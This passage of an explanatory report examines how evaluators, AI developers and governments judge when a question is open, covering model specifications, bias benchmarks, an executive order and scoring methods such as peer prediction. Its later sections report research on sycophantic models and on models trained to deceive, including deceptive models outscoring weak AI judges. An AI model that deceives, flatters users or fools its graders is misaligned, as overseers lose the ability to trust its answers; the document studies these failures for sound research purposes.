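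Evaluators could also give a probability that the question is settled instead of choosing between "open" and "settled". Suppose a panel in June 2026 gave equal weight to the two verdicts in the table for that month. It would average the penalties, so the flat sentence would lose about 0.02 and the caveated one about 0.15. If half the panel gave "settled" a weight of 0.4 and the other half 0.6, the flat sentence's penalty would be 0.022 under the first weight and 0.014 under the second. Using probabilities therefore makes moderate disagreements about whether the question is settled much less important.

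Averaging helps less with extreme disagreements, where one group may give "settled" a weight of 0 and another a weight of 1. A system trained on the average score would also learn to give an answer that no evaluator fully accepts. The average penalty is lowest when the system reports a probability of 0.875, which is too high for the evaluators who think the question is open and too low for those who think it is settled.

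The most convincing reply to the objection is to concede that people do dispute whether a question is open, but to argue that these disputes may be narrower than the disputes over its answer. The two economists who put the chance of no job losses at 30% and 80% can agree that the question is open, and most American intelligence agencies agree that the virus's origin is open even though they lean different ways. Where opponents share this view, evaluators can rely on it without taking a side. But people who are certain are the least likely to share it and the most likely to challenge a verdict. Gabbard's office and the agencies it oversees disagreed about whether the origin was open, while relying on much of the same intelligence.

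### Whether an objection is a reason for doubt

If serious people say a question is open and the evaluators think it is settled, the evaluators may have misjudged the evidence. Philosophers call such disagreement higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about the reliability of one's own reasoning rather than about the subject. If an economist complains that evaluators have ignored half the studies on employment, they should check their work, even though the complaint is not direct evidence about employment.

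Much of the philosophical discussion starts from a case by David Christensen. Two friends, equally good at mental arithmetic, split a restaurant bill. One calculates that each share is $43, and the other calculates $45. Christensen argues that both should become much less confident, because neither has any independent reason to think the other made the mistake. Philosophers call this view conciliationism. Thomas Kelly argues instead that the friend who added correctly has better evidence and may remain more confident. Kelly's view is of limited use to evaluators, because each party to a dispute will believe that its own reasoning is correct.

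But even conciliationists don't have to yield to every objection. In a variation of the restaurant case, the friend announces a share of $450, more than the entire bill, and Christensen thinks it's reasonable to conclude that the friend made a mistake. Evaluators can likewise dismiss an objection that conflicts with something they can check independently.

Political disputes are harder. Adam Elga, another conciliationist, considers two people who disagree about abortion. Because they also disagree about many connected moral and factual matters, neither regards the other as equally likely to be right, and Elga concludes that neither has to move towards the other's view. This may accurately describe how partisans see each other, but it would let evaluators who lean to one side dismiss everyone on the other as unqualified. Evaluators would be safer judging objectors by evidence that does not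 depend on the disputed subject, such as training, past accuracy and willingness to correct errors.

An objection should change the evaluators' minds only if the objector would have been less likely to make it had the question been settled. Suppose the evaluators think there is a 10% chance that a question is really open. An independent researcher would object with a probability of 60% if it were open and 5% if it were settled. When that researcher objects, the chance that the question is open rises to

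(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.57.

A trade association whose members stand to lose money would have a 95% chance of objecting whether or not it had good grounds. Its objection therefore leaves the chance that there are good grounds at 10%, where it started. So people cannot create doubt simply by objecting, provided the evaluators know how readily they object. Ten objections from organisations with the same funder add no more than one. Goldman argued much the same about a guru's disciples.

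The tobacco companies are an easy case for this method because they kept objecting as the evidence against them accumulated. In the dispute over the origin of the virus, people on both sides accused their opponents of having motives to object whatever the evidence showed. Supporters of a laboratory origin pointed out that some of the scientists who dismissed it had funded or worked with the Wuhan laboratory, while opponents pointed out that some politicians who promoted it wanted somebody to blame. If evaluators accept every such accusation, no objection will count, which is the bad-faith problem the commenter described.

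A group's record offers some protection against this. Evaluators can look at questions that almost everyone now considers settled and count how often the group objected before and after they were settled. They can learn little from the objections of a group that nearly always objects, but they should consider those of a group that stopped when the evidence came in. The method requires no guessing about motives, but it doesn't help with new groups or with a group that has objected to only one thing.

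Elga also considers what conciliationists should do when able philosophers reject conciliationism. If they follow their own advice, they must become less confident in it, so the view seems to undermine itself. Elga answers that a method for handling disagreement has to exclude disagreement about the method itself. Evaluators face a similar regress, since people can dispute whether a question is open, then whether that dispute is genuine, and so on. Evaluators can stop it by choosing their tests, experts and thresholds before they know which claims will come up, and by refusing to reopen those choices because they dislike a particular verdict. The choices will still be somewhat arbitrary, and critics can fairly challenge them, but the critics would have to argue for a different policy rather than a different verdict.

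### Capture of the evaluators

Letting evaluators decide whether a question is open is also useful to anyone who wants to control what AI systems tell people. One participant in the forum discussion feared that policymakers who read *Truthful AI* would set up prestigious "Ministries of Truth". The participant argued that, by default, companies would train AI systems to attract clicks, and people would learn not to trust the systems because they talked a good deal of nonsense. With the ministries in place, developers would train systems to repeat the party line. Where the line was false, the systems would learn to deceive people or would come to believe it, and people would trust them more because they were certified.

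A reply in *AMA on Truthful AI* called the picture of AI systems as distrusted and harmless overconfident. It argued that if AI systems repeatedly deceive people, governments or the industry itself will impose some kind of regulation. Societies would then have to choose among kinds of evaluator, because they could not realistically do without one. This answers the suggestion that everyone would be safer without truthfulness standards, but people could still wrongly trust a captured certifier. Another critic proposed calling certified systems "credible" instead of "truthful", since a system trained to satisfy evaluators may only have learned what evaluators find believable. The weaker label might make users a little more careful.

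The Covid-19 dispute shows how hard it would be to find an evaluator that both sides consider free of capture. Gabbard accused Fauci of steering the intelligence agencies away from the laboratory theory (Washington Examiner, *Gabbard accuses Fauci of steering spy agencies away from lab leak theory*). People who accept the accusation have reason to discount the agencies' earlier caution. But Gabbard was a political appointee whose office published the records under a title that overstated their contents, so people on the other side have reason to discount the later confidence.

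*Truthful AI* considers having several evaluation bodies but notes that this makes it more likely that some group will capture at least one of them. A participant in the discussion objected that this assumes most bodies start out free of capture. Nearly every evaluation body seemed to the participant to be captured to some degree, the influential ones most of all, so the participant saw value in having several because one might escape capture.

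Both arguments are correct on their own assumptions. If five independent bodies each have a 10% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is captured is 41%. If each has a 90% chance of capture, the chance that at least one is not captured is also 41%. But users benefit from an uncaptured body only if they can tell which one it is, and people who disagree about whether a question is open will probably choose different ones. The bodies also may not be independent, since one government or one wave of opinion can influence them all.

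Competing bodies could also divide the public. One participant predicted that each major ideology would have its own set of approved AI systems, and that most people, who don't fully agree with any one ideology, would have to put up with some propaganda whichever systems they chose. People's own choices could produce this without governments imposing it. A defender replied that standards could vary by use, with stricter ones for assessing the safety of nuclear weapons than for teaching children a foreign language. That would limit the division somewhat, since people of different politics have similar reasons to want accurate answers about weapons safety, but it would not help with questions about minimum wages.

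The paper's other suggestion is to decentralise evaluation, as in Wikipedia, open-source software projects or prediction markets. Contributors to such systems live in many places and are often anonymous, so nobody can easily bribe or threaten them all. Critics in the forum found this too optimistic. One pointed to complaints of left-wing bias at Wikipedia and in universities, and argued that software projects and prediction markets work well because they deal with questions whose answers become clear fairly soon, such as whether a program runs or who wins an election. On other questions, the critic wrote, we know very little about how to prevent political capture.

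One of the paper's defenders found the distinction useful but thought some academic disciplines had done fairly well on complex questions without quick feedback. Another argued that capture is a matter of degree and that researchers should measure what share of each body's answers are wrong because of bias. They could do so for capital cities and probably for vaccines. For minimum wages they would first need to know which answers are wrong, so the best available measure is consistency. Researchers could give each body pairs of claims that are equally well supported but favour opposite parties, and see whether it calls the question settled when the claim favours one party and open when it favours the other. Somebody would have to judge whether the claims are equally well supported, but researchers can reduce the room for argument by using the same invented study twice with only the direction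 of its result reversed.

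## How evaluators and governments apply the rule

No company or government appears to have adopted the caveat rule exactly as Evans and colleagues wrote it, but several apply parts of it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish instructions to their models about uncertainty and contested questions, and test the models for political bias. Outside organisations grade chatbots by standards of their own, and the US government has set conditions for the language models it buys.

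### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. The current version, announced on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This is closer to an honesty standard than a truthfulness standard, so a model could comply while being confidently wrong.

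OpenAI also wants its models to answer questions objectively. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that this remains one of the firmer defaults. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it seems likely to please them. An employer who asks for the case against a higher minimum wage can get it, but an employer who only sounds hostile to minimum wages should get the same answer as anyone else. An evaluator who applies the caveat rule needs to see the request as well as the answer, because a one-sided essay written on request would look overconfident without that context.

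In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) let users override a "user-level" default only by saying so, but hints in the conversation could override a default classed as a "guideline". The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the February 2025 version made objectivity a user-level default but expressing uncertainty only a guideline. A user who seemed impatient with caveats could have turned them off without asking.

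In October 2026, OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style, arguing that style should follow each user's preferences. Hedges are a difficult case because "it seems" affects a sentence's tone but also indicates how strong the evidence is. If a model treats hedges only as style, it will give overconfident answers to people who like brisk ones.

Versions of the Spec from 2024 and 2025 also ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Unlike the caveat rule, this ranking discourages needless hedging. But it leaves out how much better each outcome is than the next, which determines when a model should hedge.

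Suppose a confident right answer scores 4 points, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the model's probability of being right is q, it can expect 4q points from a confident answer, 1 + 2q from a hedged one and 2 from not answering. A confident answer is best when q is above 0.5 and not answering is best below that, so hedging is never the single best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, the expected score for a confident answer falls to 8q − 4, and hedging is best when q is between 0.5 and about 0.83. Both sets of points follow OpenAI's ranking, but training on them would produce quite different models. Both also require an answer key, so neither could be used to score an answer about minimum wages.

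According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update clarified how models should handle "false or unsupported premises". For example, a user might ask, "Since minimum wages destroy jobs, why do governments keep them?" The model could correct the premise if it were plainly false, but it has some support, and competent economists reject it. The model therefore has to judge how open the question is before deciding how to reply.

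OpenAI also adjusts the amount of hedging in response to complaints. Its March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing", changes the company said reflected user feedback. Such feedback probably helps more with removing needless caveats than with adding missing ones, because anyone can notice an irritating caveat, but users will notice an overconfident claim about minimum wages only if they already know that economists disagree.

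The Spec also gives limited guidance on hard cases. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new version much like the old one and complains that many of its new examples have overdetermined answers, which teach a model little about difficult decisions. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI admits its current models do not yet fully reflect the document.

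### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a comparable document, its constitution, in January 2026. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. However, the constitution is fairly specific on contested questions.

Anthropic wants Claude to match its confidence to evidence and sound reasoning, even when this puts Claude in tension with official scientific or government bodies. It also wants Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. This standard discourages needless hedging, whereas the caveat rule penalises only excess confidence.

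Allowing a model to differ from official bodies protects the kind of dissent in Evans and colleagues' round-Earth example. When the World Health Organization mission all but ruled out a laboratory accident in February 2021, a model following this standard could have said that the evidence did not justify such a strong verdict. The standard would also protect a model that had misread the evidence and wrongly trusted its own reasoning. Users could more easily tell these cases apart if the model also reported the official position and explained why it disagreed.

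On contested political questions, Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information and generally not to volunteer its own opinions. This reticence applies mainly where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, as on the shape of the Earth, Claude should say so plainly, and Anthropic warns against false balance.

This is in effect a test of whether a question is open, and it resembles Dearden's epistemic test. But Claude has no list of open questions, so it has to apply the test in each conversation. It could judge that informed people disagree about seed oils in one conversation and that they agree in another, without either user knowing.

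### How the developers test for bias

In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of political even-handedness based on 1,350 pairs of prompts about 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of work from opposite political positions, such as the case for the Democratic approach to healthcare and the case for the Republican one. A Claude model compared the two answers for depth, engagement and quality of argument. It also scored whether each answer acknowledged opposing views, including through caveats and expressions of uncertainty, and whether the tested model refused to help.

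| Model | Even-handed | Acknowledged opposing views |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 28% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Llama 4 | 66% | 31% |

Sonnet 4.5 was about as even-handed as Opus 4.1 but acknowledged opposing views much less often. A model can therefore treat two political sides alike while giving confident, one-sided answers for each. But a low score for acknowledging opposing views isn't always a fault, because a user who asks for a persuasive essay may not want it to include the other side.

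The test needs no answer key, but Anthropic had to choose the topics, and that choice largely decided what counts as contested. If it had included a pair of prompts for and against the human causes of global warming, a model that argued more convincingly for human causes would have lost marks for even-handedness. In The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*, an Anthropic spokesperson says the company trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with "equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". That aim is sensible for minimum wages, but on the causes of warming it would conflict with the constitution's warning about false balance. Anthropic has since reported results from the same kind of test in the documents that accompany new models.

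OpenAI had published its own evaluation a month earlier, in October 2025. It wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five versions of each question that ran from a strongly liberal slant to a strongly conservative one. A version of GPT-5 graded the answers for five kinds of bias. The model could

- dismiss the user's viewpoint,
- amplify the user's political slant,
- present political opinions as its own,
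- cover one side more fully than another when the user had not asked for that, or
- decline to engage without a good reason.

OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors, and that models did worst on emotionally charged prompts. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed any sign of political bias. That figure could hide a much higher rate among political answers, because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If one answer in a thousand concerned a political question, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that a tenth of the political answers were biased.

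The penalty for presenting opinions as the model's own could lower the score of the minimum-wage answer that passes in *Truthful AI*. That answer mentions the system's own reading of the evidence, which a grader might treat as a political opinion. A flat denial of job losses is overconfident and less candid, but it would avoid this penalty because it doesn't mention the system's own reading. The grader might still fault it for covering only one side.

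### Full Fact's benchmark

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, wants outsiders to do this testing. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report of its Public Interest AI Trust Benchmark, describes how fact-checkers and data scientists put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. They graded the answers to 22 questions by hand on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency covers whether a chatbot communicates uncertainty and separates fact from opinion. Civic responsibility includes giving balanced information on questions that matter to democracy.

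Full Fact wrote the benchmark answers itself, so its staff decided in advance which questions had a definite answer and which needed a balanced one. Because it published the answers with the questions, anyone who disagrees can point to the exact sentence they dispute.

The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But several left out necessary caveats, presenting rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. A similar mistake would be to say that patients pay for prescriptions, which is true of many people in England but not of people in Scotland.

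A chatbot can add such a caveat and still sound sure. "Patients in Scotland do not pay for prescriptions" is confident and correct. Hedging does not replace the caveat, so "Patients in the UK probably pay for prescriptions" is still misleading. Full Fact could mark missing caveats as failures because it knew the rules in each nation. Its findings about them are good evidence that chatbots overgeneralise on settled questions, but little evidence of how chatbots handle unsettled ones, such as the effect of minimum wages.

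The sample of questions is also small. Asking 22 questions every day for ten weeks yields 1,540 answers from each chatbot, which is plenty to show whether its answers change, but they still cover only 22 questions. If a chatbot failed on two of them and the questions were a random sample of their kind, its true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 29%.

In an earlier trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several models neutral questions about claims it was about to check, then asked them again after publishing its articles. It found 39 major errors in five months. OpenAI objected that testing through a developer interface did not reproduce ordinary use of ChatGPT, and that giving the models links to social media posts instead of the images themselves affected the results. Google said the Gemini models were out of date and that the same claims were "consistently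 debunked" when it retested them on the Gemini website. Two of the three Gemini models Full Fact had used were from the older 2.5 generation.

After Full Fact published its articles, some models corrected their answers and cited those articles. A fact-checker would welcome this when the question is whether a picture is real. On a contested question, it would weaken the test, because a model with access to the evaluator's article could score well by repeating the evaluator's opinion. An evaluator can reduce this problem by collecting the models' answers before publishing its own, as Full Fact did in the first stage of the trial.

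### Forum AI's automated grader

In a study released in May 2026, the American startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions on news subjects to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to The Straits Times. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, which it had built with input from experts in foreign affairs, geopolitics and other fields.

In the headline result, 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained at least one factual error. Even if all of those answers counted as failures, about 54% of all the election answers failed only because of the grader's verdict on bias or sources. Most of the failures therefore depended on verdicts that take more judgement than identifying a wrong date.

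Forum AI reported that biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mainly leaned right. To detect a lean, the grader needs some idea of what an unbiased answer would contain. For example, it would mark a balanced answer about the effect of minimum wages as biased if it treated the question as settled, and a firm answer as biased if it treated the question as open.

The study also counted citations of state-controlled media, which appeared in 35% of answers on foreign policy and in 51% of ChatGPT's. China's *Global Times* is a poor source on whether a Chinese policy works but a reasonable one for what the Chinese government claims about it. A grader that marks down every such citation would penalise an answer that accurately attributes a disputed claim to the government making it.

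In the finding most relevant to the caveat rule, Forum AI said that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried errors. If that holds up, readers who judge an answer's confidence by its polish will be misled most often by the answers they trust most. Anthropic responded by asking to review the underlying data, which outsiders would need to tell whether the grader had found factual mistakes or had taken a side on open questions.

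Campbell Brown, who runs Forum AI, says that AI companies are "grading their own homework", and Full Fact makes the same complaint. An independent grader has less reason to inflate a company's scores. But it still has to decide which questions are unsettled, and Full Fact's staff and Forum AI's model could classify the same question differently.

### Executive Order 14319

On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets two conditions for language models that federal agencies buy. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is "incomplete or contradictory". The second, ideological neutrality, bars a model from manipulating its answers in favour of what the order calls ideological dogmas, such as diversity, equity and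 inclusion.

The first condition requires a supplier to provide the caveat, which evaluators only tolerate. It applies when studies contradict one another and also when information is merely incomplete, such as the number of beetle species in an unexplored valley.

The result then depends on which information an agency counts as reliable. In 1960, an agency would have found the evidence on smoking contradictory if it counted the tobacco industry's research as reliable, and much less so if it excluded that research. The order doesn't define "reliable" or name anyone to decide which information qualifies.

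The White House budget office's December 2025 guidance did not fill this gap. It required agencies to write the two principles into their contracts and to collect documents from suppliers, such as usage policies and summaries of how a model works. Agencies also had to give users a way to report answers that break the principles, and had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. That month, the General Services Administration, which negotiates contracts for other agencies, proposed a standard clause that included the principles.

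In practice, the agency that holds the contract must judge whether a model complies. The Department of Labor and the Small Business Administration could receive the same unqualified statement about minimum wages and disagree about whether it needed a caveat. If a supplier fails to fix a breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. That penalty is too severe for one overconfident sentence, so agencies will probably act only on a pattern of answers, if at all.

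The order treats some disputed matters as ideology. Its list of concepts associated with diversity, equity and inclusion includes unconscious bias and systemic racism, although researchers study both and disagree about how much they explain. Suppose a model generates an answer stating that some hiring experiments find discrimination and that researchers disagree about its causes. That answer acknowledges uncertainty, as the first condition requires, but an official could still object to it under the second. A government that writes such a list partly decides which questions its suppliers may treat as open, the kind of influence that critics of *Truthful AI* feared.

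### Who decides that a question is open

| Rule or test | Who decides | What a caveat earns | What counts against a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Model Spec | The model | Fulfils the duty to be truthful about uncertainty | Concealed uncertainty, unrequested slant |
| Anthropic's constitution | Claude, using a stated test | Approval if it matches Claude's confidence | Too much or too little confidence, false balance |
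| Anthropic's paired prompts | Anthropic, through its choice of topics | A higher score for acknowledging opposing views | Unequal treatment, refusals |
| OpenAI's bias evaluation | OpenAI, through its choice of topics | No separate credit | Five kinds of political bias |
| Full Fact's benchmark | Fact-checkers, through their benchmark answers | Credit for transparency | Errors, missing caveats, lack of balance |
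| Forum AI's study | An AI grader built with expert input | No separate credit reported | Errors, bias, poor sources |
| Executive Order 14319 | The purchasing agency, by default | Fulfils the duty to acknowledge uncertainty | Breach of contract |

Only Anthropic's constitution contains a general test that someone could apply to a new question, but Anthropic's evaluation does not use it. The grader compares two answers on a topic from Anthropic's list without checking whether reasonable, informed people disagree about it. The executive order's test is incomplete because it specifies what state of the evidence calls for a caveat but not whose evidence counts. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Spec had a similar gap. They told the model to describe significant views fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources, but left it to determine which sources were reliable.

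Full Fact has no general test either, but its published benchmark answers show what it decided on each of its 22 questions. That is more useful to a critic than an unexplained score. If Full Fact and Forum AI scored the same answer about minimum wages differently, a reader could look up Full Fact's reasons. The reader would also need Forum AI's reasons to tell whether the two disagreed about the effect on employment or only about whether the question is still open.

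## Ways to score without ruling on the fact

Full Fact and Forum AI each had to decide what a good answer would contain before they could grade any. Evaluators can sometimes avoid or postpone that decision by grading something easier to check than the claim itself, such as whether a system quotes a poll correctly, whether its answers are consistent with each other, or whether its forecasts come true.

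### Scoring reports of what people say

To score by attribution, an evaluator picks out each claim that a system credits to a source, finds the source, and marks whether the system reported the source correctly. For example, an evaluator could grade a system's report of the 2013 poll of American economists on whether a $9 minimum wage would make jobs harder to find, without ruling on that question.

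*Truthful AI* likens a system that makes only easily checked claims to a knowledgeable journalist whom users can ask about anything. Such a system could report every survey of economists on minimum wages and summarise the arguments on each side. Users could get closer to the truth without an evaluator ruling on it.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to training data. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would estimate probabilities without having goals of its own. Before training, a conversion step would rewrite most sources as records that somebody made a claim, with details such as the author and date. An article saying that minimum wages cost jobs would become "agent A asserts that minimum wages cost jobs", which is true even if A is wrong. The data would state only direct measurements, outputs of computations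 and proven statements as facts.

This design only postpones the verdict. Whenever the data records that somebody asserted x, the system must consider "x is true" as a possible explanation and estimate its probability. It therefore still produces a credence about minimum wages, which evaluators would find as hard to grade as any other. Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion step must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm for it, and they assume that nobody has selected the data to mislead.

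The main weakness of attribution scoring is that it doesn't penalize selective quotation. In the 2013 poll, 34% of the economists agreed and 32% disagreed. A system that only ever mentions the 34% makes no false statement, so it gets full marks while misleading its users. Evaluators could require the system to give the full breakdown of any poll it cites, but the system could still choose which polls to cite.

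### Follow-up questions

*Truthful AI* calls its use of follow-up questions "truthfulness amplification" because they get more information from a system that is reliably truthful about simple things. A user who suspects selective quotation could ask, "Did any poll you left out give a different result?", and evaluators could check the answer without knowing anything about employment.

Some follow-up questions, such as "Is that everything you know about the topic?", are much harder to check because they are about the system itself. Until researchers can reliably inspect a system's internal workings, evaluators will have only indirect evidence, such as the system later citing a study it had not mentioned.

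Evans and colleagues also imagine an independent firm, the "AI Auditors", that judges whether conversations were misleading and publishes its rulings. Users could ask a system whether the auditors would call its last few minutes of conversation misleading. If the auditors had a long public record, that question would usually have one clearly truthful answer. But on minimum wages, auditors who call an answer misleading because it omits a study must think the study deserved a mention. The Employment Policies Institute and the Economic Policy Institute would often disagree about that, so users would be getting the auditors' opinion of what counts as balanced.

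Users may not think to ask follow-up questions, so evaluators could also train another model to ask them, and require that a system never defend one falsehood with another. This could work well against selective quotation, since the questioner could ask for contrary evidence after every one-sided answer. But a system that passes may still open with a slanted summary, and many users will read only that summary.

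### Checking that answers fit together

Evaluators can also ask a system for probabilities on logically related claims and penalise any combination that cannot be right. Suppose a system gives a 70% chance that a ten per cent rise in the minimum wage reduces employment and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it does not. These add up to 130%, when they should add up to 100%. Subtracting 15 percentage points from each would make them consistent, at 55% and 45%.

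If the rise does reduce employment, the original pair has a total Brier loss of 0.45 and the corrected pair 0.405. If it does not, the losses are 0.65 and 0.605. The correction lowers the loss by 0.045 in both cases, so an evaluator can penalize the system by 0.045 without knowing whether the rise reduces employment. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any inconsistent set of probabilities, some consistent set has a lower Brier loss whatever the facts turn out to be.

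Evaluators can also show a system the same invented study in separate conversations, with the results reversed in one of them. Suppose the system starts with a 50% probability of losses both times, rises to 70% after reading that the study found losses, and falls only to 40% after reading that it found gains. The first version multiplied the system's odds by 2.3, while the second divided them by only 1.5. The system might have a good reason for this difference, such as evidence that journals prefer one kind of result, so the evaluator should ask for its reason before penalising it.

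A system can pass all these checks and still be wrong. Suppose it gives a 2% chance that smoking causes lung cancer, a 98% chance that it does not, and a 1% chance that smoking causes more than half of all cases. These probabilities are consistent. The system would also pass the mirrored test if it dismissed all studies of smoking equally.

*What About the Scene with the Hitler Reference?* (2025) describes a consistency test that uses films and books. A model writes two true statements and two false ones about a film, and then the same model or a different one marks each statement as true, false or "I don't know" without seeing the original labels. A model that cannot recognise its own truths and lies is inconsistent. But the researchers note that a model can be consistent about a subject and still be wrong about it.

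Asking a model the same question many times has a similar weakness. *Self-consistency*, a common technique, takes a model's most frequent answer, on the theory that replies will be scattered if the model lacks the relevant knowledge. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same models with and without step-by-step reasoning. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made the wrong answers cluster more on a single one.

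### The Bayesian truth serum

In 2004 Drazen Prelec of MIT published a method, the Bayesian truth serum, for rewarding honest answers that nobody can check. It is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score each person's answer by how it relates to other people's.

1. Each respondent answers the question.
2. Each respondent predicts what share of people will give each answer.
3. An answer earns the natural logarithm of its actual share divided by its predicted share, where the predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions.
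4. Respondents lose points for inaccurate predictions.

Suppose a survey asks economists whether a 10% rise in the minimum wage would cause job losses, and they all predict that 15% of respondents will say yes.

| Answer | Actual share | Predicted share | Score for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 30% | 15% | ln(0.30/0.15) = 0.69 |
| No | 70% | 85% | ln(0.70/0.85) = −0.19 |

Each economist also loses 0.07 for the inaccurate prediction, so those who answered yes score 0.62 in total and those who answered no score −0.27. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

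This encourages honesty because people tend to overestimate how many others share their views. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) cites psychological research suggesting that people treat their own answer as an "informative sample of one". Suppose economists who expect job losses think 40% of their colleagues do too, while the other economists think only 10% do. If each group takes its estimate as exact, those who expect losses will expect to score 0.83 by saying yes and −0.24 by saying no. The others will expect to score −0.14 by saying yes and 0.04 by saying no. Both groups therefore expect to score higher by answering honestly.

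*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) sets out several assumptions that the argument requires. There must be many respondents, they must start with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and each person's opinion must be informative about other people's. Honesty is guaranteed to be the best policy only if the others are honest. As *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out, peer prediction can have other stable outcomes in which respondents score at least as well as they would by being honest, but reveal nothing. If everyone agrees in advance to say yes, and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero. If everyone reports the opposite of what they believe, they score the same as if they had all been honest.

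Even when the method works, it elicits honest opinions without establishing facts. The economists who said yes scored 0.69 because their colleagues had underestimated how many would say yes, and that underestimate is not evidence about employment.

Prelec and colleagues later proposed using the same information to find the right answer, by choosing the "surprisingly popular" one, which is more common than people predicted. For example, many people wrongly think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more popular than predicted. The method depends on a group that knows the truth and anticipates the majority's mistake, and in the debate over minimum wages both sides think they are that group.

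### Peer prediction with language models

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapts peer prediction to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after reading a second model's answer to the same question. If the estimate rises from 20% to 50%, the second model scores ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.92. The idea is that honest, informative answers help predict what others will say.

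Researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the model that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth the size of the model being trained. Asking an AI judge to rate the answers directly worked less well, even with a 7-billion-parameter judge. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, its ratings were worse than random guesses.

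Qiu and colleagues explain that a weak expert cannot work out the answer itself, so it relies heavily on what it reads. A misleading answer therefore damages its predictions more than a stronger expert's, and earns a lower score. Stronger experts could do worse. In one test, the correlation between scores and correctness was −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert, compared with 0.19 with a half-billion-parameter one.

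The method also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ less in scientific and technical subjects, which would fit the method's assumptions better. If so, the method is poorly suited to questions about minimum wages, because informed people start from such different beliefs about them.

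The method can also fail when many participants are deceptive. In one test with four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once at least two participants were deceptive. With a much smaller expert, honest answers mostly still scored higher.

Mytsyk and colleagues used the truth serum to train a model not to change its answers to please users. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 answers from SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, along with the model's predictions of how people would answer. They used the resulting scores as the training reward. The share of test questions on which a user's stated opinion changed the model's answer fell from 23% to 4%. Accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%, although the training did not use the correct answers. The test set had only 100 questions, and they trained each version of the model only once.

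The model's own belief was usually right on true-or-false questions, so training it to hold to that belief improved accuracy. The same training would make a model stick to whichever view of minimum wages it had absorbed from its data. That would be more useful to evaluators who want an honesty standard than to those who want a truthfulness standard.

### When models share mistakes

Peer prediction and majority votes become less reliable when respondents make the same mistakes. In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) combined 125 answers per question from five open models in five ways, including majority voting and the surprisingly popular rule. No method consistently beat taking a single answer. On a set of expert-level yes-or-no questions, the opposite of the surprisingly popular answer was right 80% of the time. The models were better at predicting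 one another's answers than at identifying the truth.

Shared knowledge doesn't fully explain the agreement. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues showed the models random strings of characters and made them choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models still agreed well above chance, with a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.35.

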